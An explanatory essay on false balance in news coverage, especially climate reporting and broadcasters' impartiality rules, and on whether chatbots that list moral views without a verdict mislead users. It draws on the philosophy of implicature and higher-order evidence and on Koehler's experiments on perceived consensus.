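# False balance in journalism and in chatbots' answers to moral questions

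## What false balance means in news reporting

False balance means treating two positions as near equals when one has far more support. The term comes from criticism of the press, and the usual example is coverage of climate change. Through the 1990s, the leading American newspapers often gave about the same space to scientists who held that people were warming the planet as to a few dissenters who blamed natural fluctuation. "Both-sidesing" is the everyday word for the same fault, whether or not the speaker is a journalist.

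A critic can accuse a chatbot of false balance. If asked whether some practice is wrong, the chatbot may describe two or three moral views without saying that one is better than the others. If one view is far better than the rest, the reply looks much like a falsely balanced news story. How far the resemblance goes depends on what reporters do and why, what researchers have measured, and which subjects critics of such stories had in mind.

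### The balance norm

Objectivity and balance took hold as journalism became a profession, and they distinguished its newsrooms from a partisan press (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021, *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*). The media scholar Robert Entman gave the balance norm its standard definition in 1989. He wrote that balance aims for neutrality and requires reporters to present legitimate spokespersons for the conflicting sides of any significant dispute, giving both sides "roughly equal attention". Ten years earlier, the sociologist Herbert Gans had written that journalists find "the dominant, most widespread, or most vocal positions" and then present both sides. *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), the study that did most to make false balance a research subject, quotes the two definitions together as if they matched.

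Entman's rule covers only significant disputes and legitimate spokespersons, so a reporter can follow it and still leave a crank out of the story. Gans, by contrast, was describing what newsrooms did. In his description, a position can qualify merely because its supporters are vocal, so a small group with a press office can easily get its view included.

Reporters rely on the norm of balance partly because they are in no position to judge who is right. Dunwoody and Peters, writing about science coverage in 1992, called balance "a surrogate for validity checks". Most reporters, they argued, are too short of time and specialist knowledge to find out for themselves whether a claim is true, and that includes trained science writers. Quoting an opponent takes one more telephone call, and it protects the reporter from taking the wrong side.

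Other newsroom habits also contribute to false balance. In a second article, *Climate change and journalistic norms*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2007) describe how a taste for personalities, drama and novelty leads reporters to present a body of research as a contest between named people. In April 1990, ABC's evening news told viewers that scientists were still debating whether global warming was happening, and showed parts of an on-air debate between Michael Oppenheimer, who warned of warming, and Patrick Michaels, who doubted it. The two men looked evenly matched, and viewers could not see that thousands of scientists agreed with Oppenheimer and, by the Boykoffs' reckoning, a few dozen with Michaels.

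### What Boykoff and Boykoff counted

The Boykoff brothers set out to measure how often the norm produced this kind of story. They searched for the phrase "global warming" in the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and the *Los Angeles Times* from 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen testified to Congress about human-caused warming, to 2002. They kept only news stories, excluding editorials, letters, book reviews and anything from the sports, style and property pages. This left 3,543 articles, from which they drew a sample of 636. Of these, 340 dealt with what was causing the warming. In a pilot round, the brothers independently coded the same articles and reached 93 per cent agreement. The 340 articles fell into four categories (the counts in the last column are calculated from the published percentages).

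| How the article covered the cause of warming | Share | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human causes and to natural fluctuation alone | 52.65% | 179 |
| Both sides, with the stress on the human contribution | 35.29% | 120 |
| Both sides, with the stress on doubt about the human contribution | 6.18% | 21 |
| Only the case for a human contribution | 5.88% | 20 |

A 1992 *Los Angeles Times* article follows the typical structure of a balanced story. It reports that some scientists believe carbon dioxide is leading to a potentially dangerous overheating of the planet, and then that sceptics see no evidence of warming beyond the climate's natural variations. The article describes both views accurately, but pairing them is misleading without any information about how many researchers held each view or how good their evidence was.

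The Boykoffs judged that the articles closest to the science were the 120 that gave both sides and stressed the human contribution, rather than the 20 that left the sceptics out. A reporter could therefore mention a minority view and still avoid false balance, as long as the story made clear that it was a minority view.

Judging whether coverage is biased requires a benchmark, and the Boykoffs used the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. For each year they compared the proportion of balanced accounts in the newspapers with the proportion in the scientific literature. They expressed the gap as a z-score, which is a difference divided by the size of difference that chance alone would usually produce. A score above 1.96 is conventionally considered statistically significant. In 1988 and 1989 the scores were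 1.61 and 1.48, and most articles stressed the human contribution. The score rose to 4.77 in 1990 and 6.41 in 1992, and stayed above the threshold in every year to 2002. These scores show in which years the gap was unlikely to be due to chance, but they are a poor guide to its size, because a z-score grows with the number of articles and the sample was larger in years when global warming was in the news.

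American reporters followed the same balance norm in 1988 as in 1992, but in 1988 it did no visible harm. On the Boykoffs' account, more opponents became available to quote around 1990. The IPCC issued its first assessment in August 1990, the issue became a matter of party politics, and a small, well-publicised group of sceptics began to dispute the findings. Government officials, often using the sceptics' arguments, overtook scientists as the most quoted sources. Some of this was deliberate. In 1998 someone leaked to the press a draft plan by oil companies, trade associations and conservative policy groups to recruit and train scientists who doubted the consensus, with a media budget of $600,000. The planners understood that newsrooms with a rule about hearing both sides would print a second side if somebody provided one, and one of their measures of success was the percentage of news articles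 that raised questions about climate science.

The IPCC grew more confident over these years. Its second assessment, in the mid-1990s, went no further than a "discernible" human influence on the climate. An article that split its attention evenly in 1990 was therefore less out of step with the science than the same article would have been in 2002, but the coding puts both in one category. This somewhat weakens the figures for the early 1990s but hardly affects those for the later years. A separate measure in the paper, on what governments should do about warming, drew a more serious objection in *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), a post on the blog Inkstain. Its writer otherwise accepted that the coverage of the science had a false balance problem.

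Critics have made the same complaint about coverage of the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. News reports presented Andrew Wakefield's claim that the vaccine was linked to autism alongside the research against it, giving the impression that the two had similar support.

This evidence comes from content analysis of newspaper articles, which can't show whether readers noticed the even division of space, took it for an even division among scientists, or changed their minds. Maxwell Boykoff sometimes wrote as though he had measured these things. In *The Disconnect of News Reporting From Scientific Evidence*, an article for journalists in Nieman Reports, he concluded from the newspaper finding that the press had presented the public with a "raging debate" among scientists, and so had affected public understanding. The 2004 paper is more careful. In a footnote, the brothers deny claiming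 a simple causal line from balanced reporting to public attitudes.

Causation could also run the other way. DeSmog's *Clumsy Media Bias Dwindling, But U.S. Still Behind the U.K* (2007) called this a chicken-and-egg problem, since newspapers may have misinformed Republicans about the climate, or politicians may have biased the newspapers. Only experiments that show readers balanced and unbalanced texts can separate the two effects.

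### How climate coverage changed

People kept citing the figure of 52.65 per cent after the pattern it describes had faded. Maxwell Boykoff's *Flogging a dead norm* (2007) extended the count to 2006 and added British papers. It found that American coverage still diverged significantly from the scientific consensus in 2003 and 2004, but that the divergence declined in 2005 and 2006. It found no major divergence in Britain in any of the four years. According to DeSmog, American papers in 2003 gave the story a "he said/she said" treatment more than 35 per cent of the time, while British papers quoted contrarians in 1.67 per cent of their stories. So the norm of balance affected American coverage more than British coverage, even though papers in both countries published in English and had access to the same IPCC reports.

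It is less clear why the American papers changed. The science journalist Chris Mooney gave some credit to the release of Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth* in May 2006. In *Why Was U.S. Science Scared to Challenge ExxonMobil?*, Mooney explained the difference between the countries by pointing to their scientific institutions. The Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific academy, had written to ExxonMobil in 2006 to object to its support for views outside the scientific mainstream, and no American body had done the same. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is based on a test.

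In the largest follow-up, McAllister and colleagues, including Maxwell Boykoff, coded 4,856 articles published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers in Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States. Of these, 2,662 discussed the causes of climate change. In line with the science, 2,397 of them (90 per cent) presented human activity as a significant cause. Another 150 (under 6 per cent) gave human and natural causes equal standing, and 113 played down or denied the human contribution. The *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* were also in the earlier study, which allows a rough comparison. Balanced accounts made up 6.9 per cent of the relevant articles in the *Times* and 3.9 per cent in the *Post*, compared with more than half across the four papers in the earlier study.

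The comparison is rough because the methods differ. McAllister and colleagues searched for "climate change" as well as "global warming", and they included letters and editorials, which the Boykoffs had left out. Their yearly z-scores also measure something different, comparing each year with the average year in the sample rather than with the science. The gap between 53 per cent and 6 per cent is too large for these differences alone to explain.

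Accuracy was lowest in 2010, at 82 per cent, after the Copenhagen climate summit and the theft of emails from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia. It was highest in 2015, at 96 per cent. The least accurate papers were Canada's *National Post* (71 per cent), Sydney's *Daily Telegraph* with its Sunday edition (71 per cent) and Britain's *Daily Mail* with its Sunday edition (73 per cent), all three on the political right.

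The *National Post* and the *Daily Mail*, though, ran more articles that played down or denied the human contribution than articles that were balanced. Articles of the first kind made up 20 per cent of the *Post*'s relevant articles and 19 per cent of the *Mail*'s, while balanced articles made up 9 per cent at each paper. Rejecting the science outright is a different fault from false balance, and a rule about equal time would not fix it.

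McAllister and colleagues concluded that it was time to stop making blanket statements that balanced coverage dominates climate reporting. They noted that other researchers had cited the 2004 paper 808 times since 2016, often as evidence of a continuing problem. They did not declare the problem over, and cited a 2020 study by Wetts, which found that press releases opposing climate action received about twice as much coverage in three American newspapers as press releases supporting it.

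### The rules that broadcasters adopted

Some newsrooms rewrote their rules, and the BBC is the best-documented case because it did so repeatedly. In a 2008 report to the BBC Trust, then its governing body, BBC management accepted that the centre ground in climate science had "shifted markedly" and that coverage should focus on the consensus (Snopes, 2018). The geneticist Steve Jones then reviewed the BBC's science coverage. In his 2011 report, he found that climate change deniers still appeared on air, though they had been marginal to the science for at least three years. In a passage reprinted by the New Statesman, he attributed this to an "over-diligent search for due impartiality", or for a controversy, and noted that what the BBC broadcast sometimes contrasted with its clear written guidelines.

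*Section 4 Impartiality*, from an earlier edition of the BBC's editorial guidelines, set a standard of "due weight". It did not require equal time, and minority views did not need to have the same weight as the prevailing consensus.

The BBC was slow to change its practice. Carbon Brief's *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change* reports that Lord Lawson, a former Chancellor who chaired a climate-sceptic lobby group, made false claims about the climate on the BBC radio programme *Today* in August 2017, and that the regulator Ofcom ruled in April 2018 that the BBC had broken broadcasting rules by failing to challenge him sufficiently. The BBC issued its guidance on climate reporting later that year. Its *Climate change crib sheet* told staff that man-made climate change exists and that "you do not need a 'denier' to balance the debate". A newer edition of the BBC guidelines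 states more generally that "false equivalence does not achieve impartiality".

The organisation had accepted the principle for most of the ten years between the management report and the crib sheet, but its reporters kept booking a second guest for the opposing view. This fits Dunwoody and Peters' explanation, since a change to the guidelines doesn't give a producer on deadline more time or expertise.

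The American network National Public Radio (NPR) changed its definition of fairness in 2012. Its 2003 code of ethics said that "fair" meant presenting all important views on a subject. The handbook that replaced it asks staff to be "fair to the truth". The press critic Jay Rosen welcomed the change on his blog PressThink and drew attention to the instruction that reporters must tell the audience when the balance of evidence weighs heavily on one side. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, NPR's ombudsman Edward Schumacher-Matos thought that reporters had been hiding behind the old rules, which let them write he-said-she-said stories that were accurate but not fair.

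Each of these rules depends on evidence. NPR's reporters must consider the balance of evidence, and the BBC does not require its staff to give equal weight to views with less evidence behind them. PBS's *Avoiding False Equivalence* describes the fault as making two sides seem to have equal merit when one relies on factual evidence and the other does not. A producer can apply such a rule to the cause of global warming, but it is much harder to see how she would apply it to euthanasia, where the two sides may agree on every fact.

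### The limit that the critics set

Early critics of false balance distinguished political and social issues from scientific ones. In a 1998 passage quoted by Boykoff and Boykoff, the journalist Ross Gelbspan wrote that on political and social issues, giving each side's best case the same weight is "a fundamental check on biased reporting". He thought the trouble starts when reporters apply the same rule to science and present competing views as though they had equal scientific weight. The Boykoffs called this reasonable on its surface and set out to see how it held up in practice. Their count of articles on the cause of warming tests only Gelbspan's claim about science, not his view that equal weight is right for political and social issues.

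The NeuroLogica Blog (2018), commenting on the BBC's troubles, argued that balance applies strongly to political reporting because there are often literally two sides, and neither is objectively right or wrong.

This reason differs from Gelbspan's. Gelbspan worried that reporters' own opinions might colour the story, and giving each side equal weight keeps those opinions out whether or not one side is right. The blog's argument depends on there being no right side. Someone who thinks that a moral question can have a clearly better answer must reject the blog's reason for that question, but could still accept Gelbspan's, since a speaker with a large audience and opinions of its own may need a check on them even where there is a truth to be found.

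Accusing a chatbot of false balance on a moral question extends the idea beyond the cases its first critics developed it for. The accusation may still be right, but the climate studies cannot prove it. The accusation consists of three claims, each of which needs its own support: that the answer treats the views as equals, that readers infer from this that both are reasonable even though the answer never says so, and that the views are not both reasonable because one is clearly better.

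A charge of false balance claims that a report treats views equally, that the views are not equally well supported, and that readers will infer from the equal treatment that they are equally well supported. For climate coverage, the Boykoffs established the first claim by counting, relied on the IPCC for the second, and left the third to other researchers. Moral questions have no equivalent of the IPCC. The charge against a chatbot fails if its list of opinions in fact gives one view more weight, if readers don't infer equal support from the list, or if careful people disagree about the question for good reasons.

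## How presenting two sides can imply that both are reasonable

A speaker who describes two moral views rarely says that they are about equally reasonable, but readers can infer this from the way the speaker answers. Implied parity is this unstated suggestion. Philosophers have traced it to the ordinary rules of conversation and to the evidence an audience gets from a speaker's choice of what to include.

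### What a cooperative speaker leaves unsaid

The philosopher Paul Grice noticed that people regularly convey more than their words mean. Someone who asks "Could you close the door?" wants the door closed, and the hearer understands this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains that a conversational implicature is, roughly, something a hearer can work out from how a speaker said something rather than from what the speaker said. On Grice's account, hearers can do this because they assume that the speaker is cooperating with them, and they expect a cooperative speaker to try to tell the truth, to give as much information as the conversation needs and no more, to be relevant, and to be clear. If the words alone seem to break one of these maxims, the hearer looks for something further the speaker must have had in mind.

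Suppose a woman asks a friend who has kept aquariums for years whether it is wrong to keep an octopus in a small tank. He replies that some people think it is cruel, while others think an octopus is content as long as it gets enough food. She will probably take the second opinion seriously because he mentioned it. He left out nearly everything else people believe about octopuses, so he presumably thinks this opinion is relevant to her question, which it would not be if it had no merit.

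So far she can conclude only that both opinions deserve a hearing, and one could still be much weaker. But she also assumes that her friend is following the maxim about giving enough information. She asked whether it was wrong, and if he knew that the reasons strongly favored one side, that would have been the most useful thing to tell her. Since he didn't say so, she concludes that he knows of no such difference.

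Both inferences depend on what the listener believes about the speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theories like Grice's tend to predict too many implicatures, and that speakers often have goals other than being cooperative. A judge who describes both sides of a case before her court to dinner guests isn't suggesting that the sides are equally strong, because the guests know she must not give her opinion. Anyone who thinks a speaker has a rule against taking sides should read little into the speaker's silence about which side is better. People infer that the sides are equally strong when they think the speaker would have said so if one were better.

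### Selection as evidence

Grice's account requires the audience to guess at the speaker's thoughts. Neil Levy (2019), in *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position*, reaches a similar result by considering what evidence the choice of a speaker gives an audience. No-platforming is preventing people from contributing to a public debate because their views seem dangerous or unacceptable. Levy thinks that its opponents consider only first-order evidence, the arguments for and against the speaker's claims, and overlook higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how good somebody's evidence or reasoning is. For example, a drunk man may find the case for booking a flight to Las Vegas compelling. His drunkenness gives him a reason to doubt his judgment, though it is no argument against Las Vegas.

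On Levy's view, an invitation to speak at a university is also higher-order evidence. The organisers chose the speaker from many candidates, so the audience has reason to think that she is competent and sincere and that her opinion deserves a respectful hearing. The strength of this evidence depends on the prestige of the venue and on how people think speakers are selected. A man on a soapbox at Hyde Park Corner gains no credibility from speaking there, because he selected himself. Levy gives the example of *Root Cause*, a 2019 documentary that promoted the discredited claim that root-canal treatments cause cancer. Being on YouTube, where users post what they like, would not have made the film more credible. Being on Netflix and Amazon made it a little more credible, because they choose what to show, even if they aren't very selective.

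This creates a problem for newsrooms that try to be fair by adding a second guest. If a university hosts a climate sceptic and later invites someone to balance her, the second speaker can answer her arguments, but arguments about the climate do not reduce the credibility she gained from being invited. Levy thinks that other kinds of reply can weaken it. Someone might show that she was invited because she is the dean's cousin or made a large donation, or attack her own credibility (by pointing out that the oil industry funds her, for example) or that of the people who invited her. Replying to a reader, he noted that creationists have sought debates with prominent scientists so that they could say they had taken part.

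In *No-Platforming and Higher-Order Evidence, or Anti-Anti-No-Platforming*, Levy (2019) calls the evidence that a platform provides "genuine". People who become more confident in a view because a respected institution gave it a platform are responding sensibly to that evidence, even if the view is false and the evidence misled them.

Peters and Nottelmann (2021), in *Weighing the costs*, object that excluding dissenting speakers also provides evidence, because it gives the public a reason to suspect that a university's scholars reach their conclusions without facing serious opposition. They also cite psychological research in which people judged arguments more harshly when the arguments threatened their own political commitments. Organisers who feel certain that a moral view is false may therefore be less reliable than they think. *Not up for debate*, a 2026 article about universities, similarly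 finds some reasons against no-platforming on settled issues and some reasons for it on unsettled ones.

These objections concern whether withholding a platform does more harm than good, and they do not refute Levy's claim that a platform confers credibility. Peters and Nottelmann accept that the risk of misleading an audience should be weighed. They add that omitting a view also gives readers evidence, so a list of moral views that leaves out a reasonable one misleads them.

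### A worked example with invented numbers

How much a mention should count depends on the source. A small calculation with invented numbers makes this precise.

A reader has heard of some moral view and gives it a 10 per cent chance of being reasonable, meaning that a careful and informed person could hold it. A source then mentions the view. The reader believes that this source mentions 90 per cent of reasonable views and only 10 per cent of unreasonable ones. Out of 1,000 views like this one, 100 would be reasonable and 900 would not. The source would mention 90 of the reasonable views and 90 of the unreasonable ones. Half of the views it mentions are therefore reasonable, and the reader should now give the view a 50 per cent chance. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result:

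(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

Now suppose the source is a reflexive lister, which mentions 90 per cent of all views, good or bad. It would mention 90 reasonable views and 810 unreasonable ones, so the chance that a view it mentions is reasonable stays at 10 per cent. The middle row of the table is for a reader who thinks the source is equally likely to be of either kind.

| What the reader believes about the source | Chance that it mentions a reasonable view | Chance that it mentions an unreasonable view | Chance that a mentioned view is reasonable |
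|---|---|---|---|
| It is selective | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| It may be selective or reflexive, with equal chances | 90% | 50% | about 17% |
| It lists views by reflex | 90% | 90% | 10% |

A source that lists both sides by reflex misleads only readers who think it is selective about which views it includes. They raise their estimate that the view is reasonable to 50 per cent, when it should have stayed at 10. Readers who know that the source always lists both sides learn nothing about the view from its inclusion. A fair amount of suspicion removes most of the effect, since the reader in the middle row moves only from 10 to about 17 per cent.

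The calculation also shows that mentioning two views does not by itself make them seem equally reasonable. Suppose the same source, which the reader thinks selective, also mentions a rival view that the reader already considered 90 per cent likely to be reasonable. That figure rises to about 99 per cent. The weaker view has risen a good deal too, but at 50 per cent it is still well behind. To conclude that the two are equals, the reader must also take the source's failure to say which is better as a sign that neither is.

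The effect also depends on what the reader already believes. Someone who thinks a defence of slavery has a one in a thousand chance of being reasonable should raise this to slightly less than one in a hundred on seeing it in a selective source. In practice, they would be more likely to decide that the source isn't selective. A list can do far more damage when one answer is clearly better and the reader doesn't know it.

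In practice, a chatbot mentions only a few moral views, probably familiar ones, not 90 per cent of all those that people have held. If familiar moral views are reasonable more often than obscure ones, then even a list compiled without judging quality gives a reader who didn't know which views were common some evidence that the listed views are reasonable.

### From disagreement to doubt

A reader who thinks that two views both deserve a hearing may then make a common mistake that the philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey call bothsiderism. They use the word for a way of reasoning about a disagreement, whereas in everyday use "both-sidesing" is something a speaker does. Someone notices that people disagree about a claim, takes this to show that the evidence doesn't settle it, and so looks for a compromise, suspends judgment or insists that the discussion continue. Aikin and Casey call this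 "reasoning about reasons", because a person can do it without examining the evidence for the claim.

Inferring that both sides of a disagreement are reasonable is sometimes justified. Giulia Terzian's *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* (2025) gives the example of an unsigned painting whose owner knows nothing about art and takes it to the only two experts in a university department. One attributes it to a famous painter and the other doesn't. The owner has no reason to trust one expert over the other, so it is sensible to suspend judgment. A newspaper reader might come across a similar dispute in a report that doesn't mention that one expert used a method almost all art historians reject. The reader has the same grounds as the owner for suspending judgment and does so, but this time the conclusion is unwarranted.

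Terzian's main example is a BBC Radio Cambridgeshire broadcast from the summer of 2018. The climate campaigner Rupert Read was to debate a man who denied climate change, but Read refused and a virologist took his place. The presenter asked, "Is climate change real?" Terzian argues that this wording already presented the matter as open, whereas asking which measures governments should take first would not have. The BBC also gave its listeners two pieces of misleading higher-order evidence. Inviting the denier suggested that he was credible, as Levy points out. Broadcasting a disagreement between two apparently credible people suggested that the evidence was divided, since divided evidence is usually why credible people disagree.

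Listeners with independent knowledge could have explained the disagreement by concluding that one guest was incompetent or insincere. But most listeners are not climate scientists, and the BBC may have been their main source of information about what scientists think. Terzian argues that suspending judgment may have been rational for them, even though it counts as the fallacy that Aikin and Casey describe. She therefore puts most of the blame on the broadcaster. It needn't have intended to mislead anyone, and might have expected its audience to notice that the denier was a poor witness. She uses the philosopher Jennifer Saul's term "audience-implicature" for something that an audience reasonably takes a speaker to have implied, whether or not the speaker meant it. In her view, a broadcaster that could have foreseen the inference is either reckless or negligent.

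According to Terzian, listeners can infer from a balanced report that both guests meet some minimum standard of credibility and that the evidence does not decide between them. She doesn't claim they can infer that the guests are equals. But even the weaker inference is a serious error when the evidence overwhelmingly favors one side.

Her reasoning also applies to moral questions, though people usually depend less on others to answer them. Someone without a laboratory has to rely on others about the cause of global warming, but usually has moral convictions already, along with some experience of cruelty, promises and unfairness, and can weigh the arguments in a list directly. Levy's kind of evidence should therefore count for less on whether it is wrong to torment an animal than on how much carbon dioxide warms the planet. It could count for a good deal on a moral question the reader has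 never considered, such as whether parents may select an embryo for its sex.

In *Bothsiderism*, Casey cites a *New York Times* tweet about civility that paired Donald Trump's remarks about illegal immigrants as "murders and thieves" with the fact that some of his opponents "respond with rage". Casey takes this to imply that openly racist speech and angry replies to it balance each other. The pairing could suggest that the two were morally comparable without anyone at the paper having to write it. Casey counts attention to both sides as a virtue of careful thinkers that can turn into a vice.

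### Reporting a view and vouching for it

A reporter can reply that recording who believes what endorses nobody. "She thinks it is wrong and he thinks it is permissible" is true if they hold those views. Terzian accepts that in he-said/she-said reporting, where a journalist quotes one side and then the other, the journalist explicitly commits only to having attributed the statements correctly, so the dispute is about what the journalist implies.

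Mona Simion (2016), in *Epistemic Norms and 'He Said/She Said' Reporting*, answers the defence by asking why a quotation is news at all. A politician's statement can inform readers about its subject or about the politician. If it is quoted to show what the politician is like, readers need to know whether it is true, because otherwise they can't tell whether the politician is honest or a liar. When a report leaves that out, readers can only assume that the quotation is meant to inform them about its subject.

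Simion's example is Sarah Palin's claim in August 2009 that Barack Obama's health policy would make sick people appear before a "death panel". The proposal contained no such panel, but more than 60 per cent of the mainstream American media covered the claim only by quoting it alongside a denial from Obama's side. Simion argues that such a report implies both that the two quotations help to show whether the claim is true and that the reporter has nothing further to tell readers in the time available. Neither implication was justified. Palin and Obama's chief of staff both stood to gain from lying, so their word was poor evidence. The reporter could also easily have found out more, because in Simion's version of the case the election is weeks away and the reporter could have read the proposal in a few days.

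Simion allows an exception for emergencies. Suppose an engineer calls a reporter to warn that the main bridge in town is about to collapse, and the only other bridge expert says it is safe. The reporter should broadcast both opinions immediately, because there is no time to check and people may die. The reporter can then truthfully say that this is all anyone can report. The reporter or the station's owner may still deserve blame for having too few reliable sources or too few staff.

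She distinguishes between reporting a moral view, which means telling people that somebody holds it, and vouching for it, which means suggesting, openly or by implication, that it is a credible answer to the question under discussion. The defence that a report endorses nothing holds when a speaker only reports a view, but fails when the context implies that the view is credible.

Whether a list of views implies that they are reasonable usually depends on the question. If a student asks how different religions have regarded suicide, a list of beliefs is a complete answer. Each belief is relevant because somebody held it, so the list does not imply that any of them is reasonable. If the student asks whether suicide is wrong, a belief is relevant only if it helps to answer that question, so the same list tends to imply that the beliefs are reasonable.

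Simion explicitly leaves moral issues out of her argument, because people dispute whether moral claims can be true at all. Terzian mentions the moral standing of slavery among the subjects that false balance can distort, but she develops her argument for factual claims. Extending these arguments to morality requires assuming that some answers to a moral question are better than others, and neither author defends that assumption. Someone who instead thinks of moral opinions as similar to tastes in food will read a list of them as a survey of tastes, and will not conclude that the reasons for them are evenly matched.

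### When a chatbot answers with a list

A newspaper article that describes a quarrel without settling it may simply be an article about the quarrel, since the reader hasn't asked the reporter anything. But a user who asks a chatbot "Is this wrong?" has requested a verdict, meaning a statement that one answer is better than the others. If the chatbot gives a listing answer, which sets out several moral views without a verdict, the user will naturally look for a reason. One possible explanation is that the question is open, and that informed and careful people disagree about it for good reasons. The inference that the views are equally reasonable is strongest here, because the chatbot has left out exactly what the user requested.

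Simion's test helps show when the inference does harm. An answer that only lists the two sides suggests that the speaker can't usefully go further. This is roughly true of an open moral question, so the user learns something accurate about the state of the debate, but it is false of a settled one, where one answer is clearly better. The chatbot also has no deadline like the one that excused the reporter in the bridge example, because a question about slavery doesn't need an answer before there is time to think it through.

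In other ways the inference is weaker in chat than in print. Under Grice's principle, speakers should contribute what the conversation needs at its current stage, and a first reply may only be the start of a longer exchange. Unlike a reader of a printed article, the user can ask which view has the best arguments, or whether the chatbot meant to suggest that the views were equal. A user who sees the list as a starting point has less reason to infer anything from the lack of a verdict.

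The chance to ask a follow-up question protects only users who ask one. Someone who has already concluded that the two sides are evenly balanced has little reason to ask. If users do ask and receive another list, they have more reason to infer that the sides are balanced, since the chatbot has now passed up two chances to distinguish them. But it also becomes more plausible that the chatbot won't give a verdict on any question of this kind.

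Levy's argument is harder to apply to chatbots, because nobody has invited a speaker. Chatbots will often argue for almost any position on request, so a view that appears at the user's request gains no more credibility than a film does when its maker uploads it to YouTube. But when a chatbot lists two or three views that the user did not request, the user may reasonably suppose that it left out the many others for a reason. If the chatbot lists views automatically, the user has credited it with a judgment that it did not make.

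A regular user can learn how to interpret a chatbot's lists of perspectives by asking it a moral question whose answer is not in doubt, such as whether it is wrong to torture a child for fun. If it replies with a list, its lists on other subjects are very weak evidence that the views in them are reasonable. If it gives a plain verdict, the user has a reason to treat its lists elsewhere as a sign that the question is open. Those lists are then more likely to mislead if the chatbot gives them for some other reason, for example because a subject is politically sensitive.

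## What balanced presentation does to people's beliefs

Seeing two opposing views could change a person's own view of the question, or it could change perceived consensus, which is how much agreement the person thinks there is among experts or among people in general. One can change without the other, since someone may finish a televised climate debate thinking that scientists are divided and still feel sure that people are warming the planet. Most experiments on false balance have measured perceived consensus, a few have measured both, and hardly any have dealt with morality.

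### Film critics and exact counts

The psychologist Derek Koehler tested whether false balance misleads people even when they know how many experts are on each side. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), he gave every participant the exact numbers, and some participants also read a comment from each side. The comments added no information about how many experts agreed, so they should not have affected participants' judgments of the level of agreement.

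His first three studies used films from 2013 and their scores on Metacritic, a website that scores each professional review from 0 to 100 and combines the results into an overall score. Koehler chose five films that most critics had praised and five mediocre ones that had divided them, and removed the titles and names. The participants, Americans doing paid tasks online, saw a table showing how many reviews of each film were positive, mixed or negative, and estimated its overall score. The control group saw only the table. The balance group also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews, labelled as such.

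Koehler measured how sharply people separated the good films from the mediocre ones. He put each person's ten estimates on a common scale by subtracting that person's average and dividing by the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the estimates were), then subtracted the average for the mediocre films from the average for the good ones. The balance group separated the films less sharply in all three studies, with effect sizes (differences between the groups in standard deviations) of 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The largest effect came from the third study, in which participants had to rate each excerpt before estimating the film's score, so they could not skip the excerpts. Koehler suspected that the effect might be stronger in ordinary reading, where quotations attract more attention than a background statement about numbers.

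The effect looks smaller in the raw estimates. In the first study, the balance group gave the good films an average of 88.4 and the mediocre ones 54.1, while the control group gave them 90.0 and 54.6. In the second study, the gap between good and mediocre films was 32.8 points with comments and 33.2 without. Since the gap hardly changed, the comments in that study probably made people's estimates more erratic within each set of films rather than making good and mediocre films look alike. The gap did shrink in the third study, from 35.1 points to 30.5.

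Koehler also asked participants in the third study how much the critics had agreed with one another. Perceived agreement averaged 2.53 in the balance group and 3.63 in the control group, a much larger difference than any in the estimates. Some of this difference may not be a mistake, because the question was about the reviews participants had seen, and the balance group had just read ten pairs of sharply opposed excerpts. A third group, which read two middling excerpts about each film, averaged 4.48, well above the control group. People seem to have generalised from whichever examples they saw, so quoting two similar reviews can also make critics seem to agree more than they do.

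Koehler reported every exclusion of data. He dropped 11 of 195 participants in the first study, 25 of 300 in the second and 20 of 301 in the third, either because they failed an attention check or because they distinguished too poorly between the good and mediocre films. The second reason depends on the outcome he was testing, so if the comments had badly confused some readers, the rule would have removed the clearest cases and made the effect look smaller than it was. He later dropped four more people from the third study, all in the control group, because their estimates averaged below 40. Dropping them made little difference to the result in question, the distance between people's estimates and the real Metacritic scores. The comments made estimates significantly less accurate only in the first study.

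### Economists on taxes, taxis and wages

Two critics can disagree about a film without either being wrong, because a film's quality is partly a matter of taste. Koehler's last study instead used statements that economists had judged true or false. The statements came from the University of Chicago's business school, which polls a panel of leading economists every month. He chose two on which the panel largely agreed and two on which it was split.

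| Statement put to the panel | Agreed | Uncertain | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax would cut emissions at less cost than fuel-economy rules for cars | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Letting taxis raise prices at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why American median wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

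Koehler studied 393 people, after excluding nine whose answers were incomplete. Each saw one statement with the panel's percentages, and about half also saw comments from an economist who agreed and one who disagreed. On the carbon tax, the one who agreed called the matter "as clear as economics gets", and the other objected that no sufficient carbon tax was feasible worldwide.

Participants then rated how much the panel agreed, gave the probability that two economists picked at random would share an opinion, and predicted how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement. The table of percentages gives the answer to the second of these questions. For the carbon tax, the chance that two economists both agree, are both uncertain or both disagree is

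0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02² ≈ 0.87

and for the minimum wage the same sum gives about 0.35. Nobody needed the comments to work this out, though few people would do the arithmetic.

The comments reduced perceived agreement on the two statements where the economists largely agreed, and had little effect on the other two. Koehler combined the three answers into one score and found that the effect of the comments depended on the level of consensus (p = 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce so strong a pattern about once in a thousand studies). Taken separately, the general rating of agreement and the question about two economists showed the effect clearly, but the prediction about 20 economists did not (p = 0.107). That prediction came closest to reading a number off the table, so the comments may have changed people's impression of the dispute more than their understanding of the numbers.

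People who had read the comments on the high-consensus statements were also less inclined to say that economists agreed enough to guide government policy. Their ratings also depended on the order of the comments, averaging 3.25 out of 5 when the comment in favour came first and 2.87 when the comment against did.

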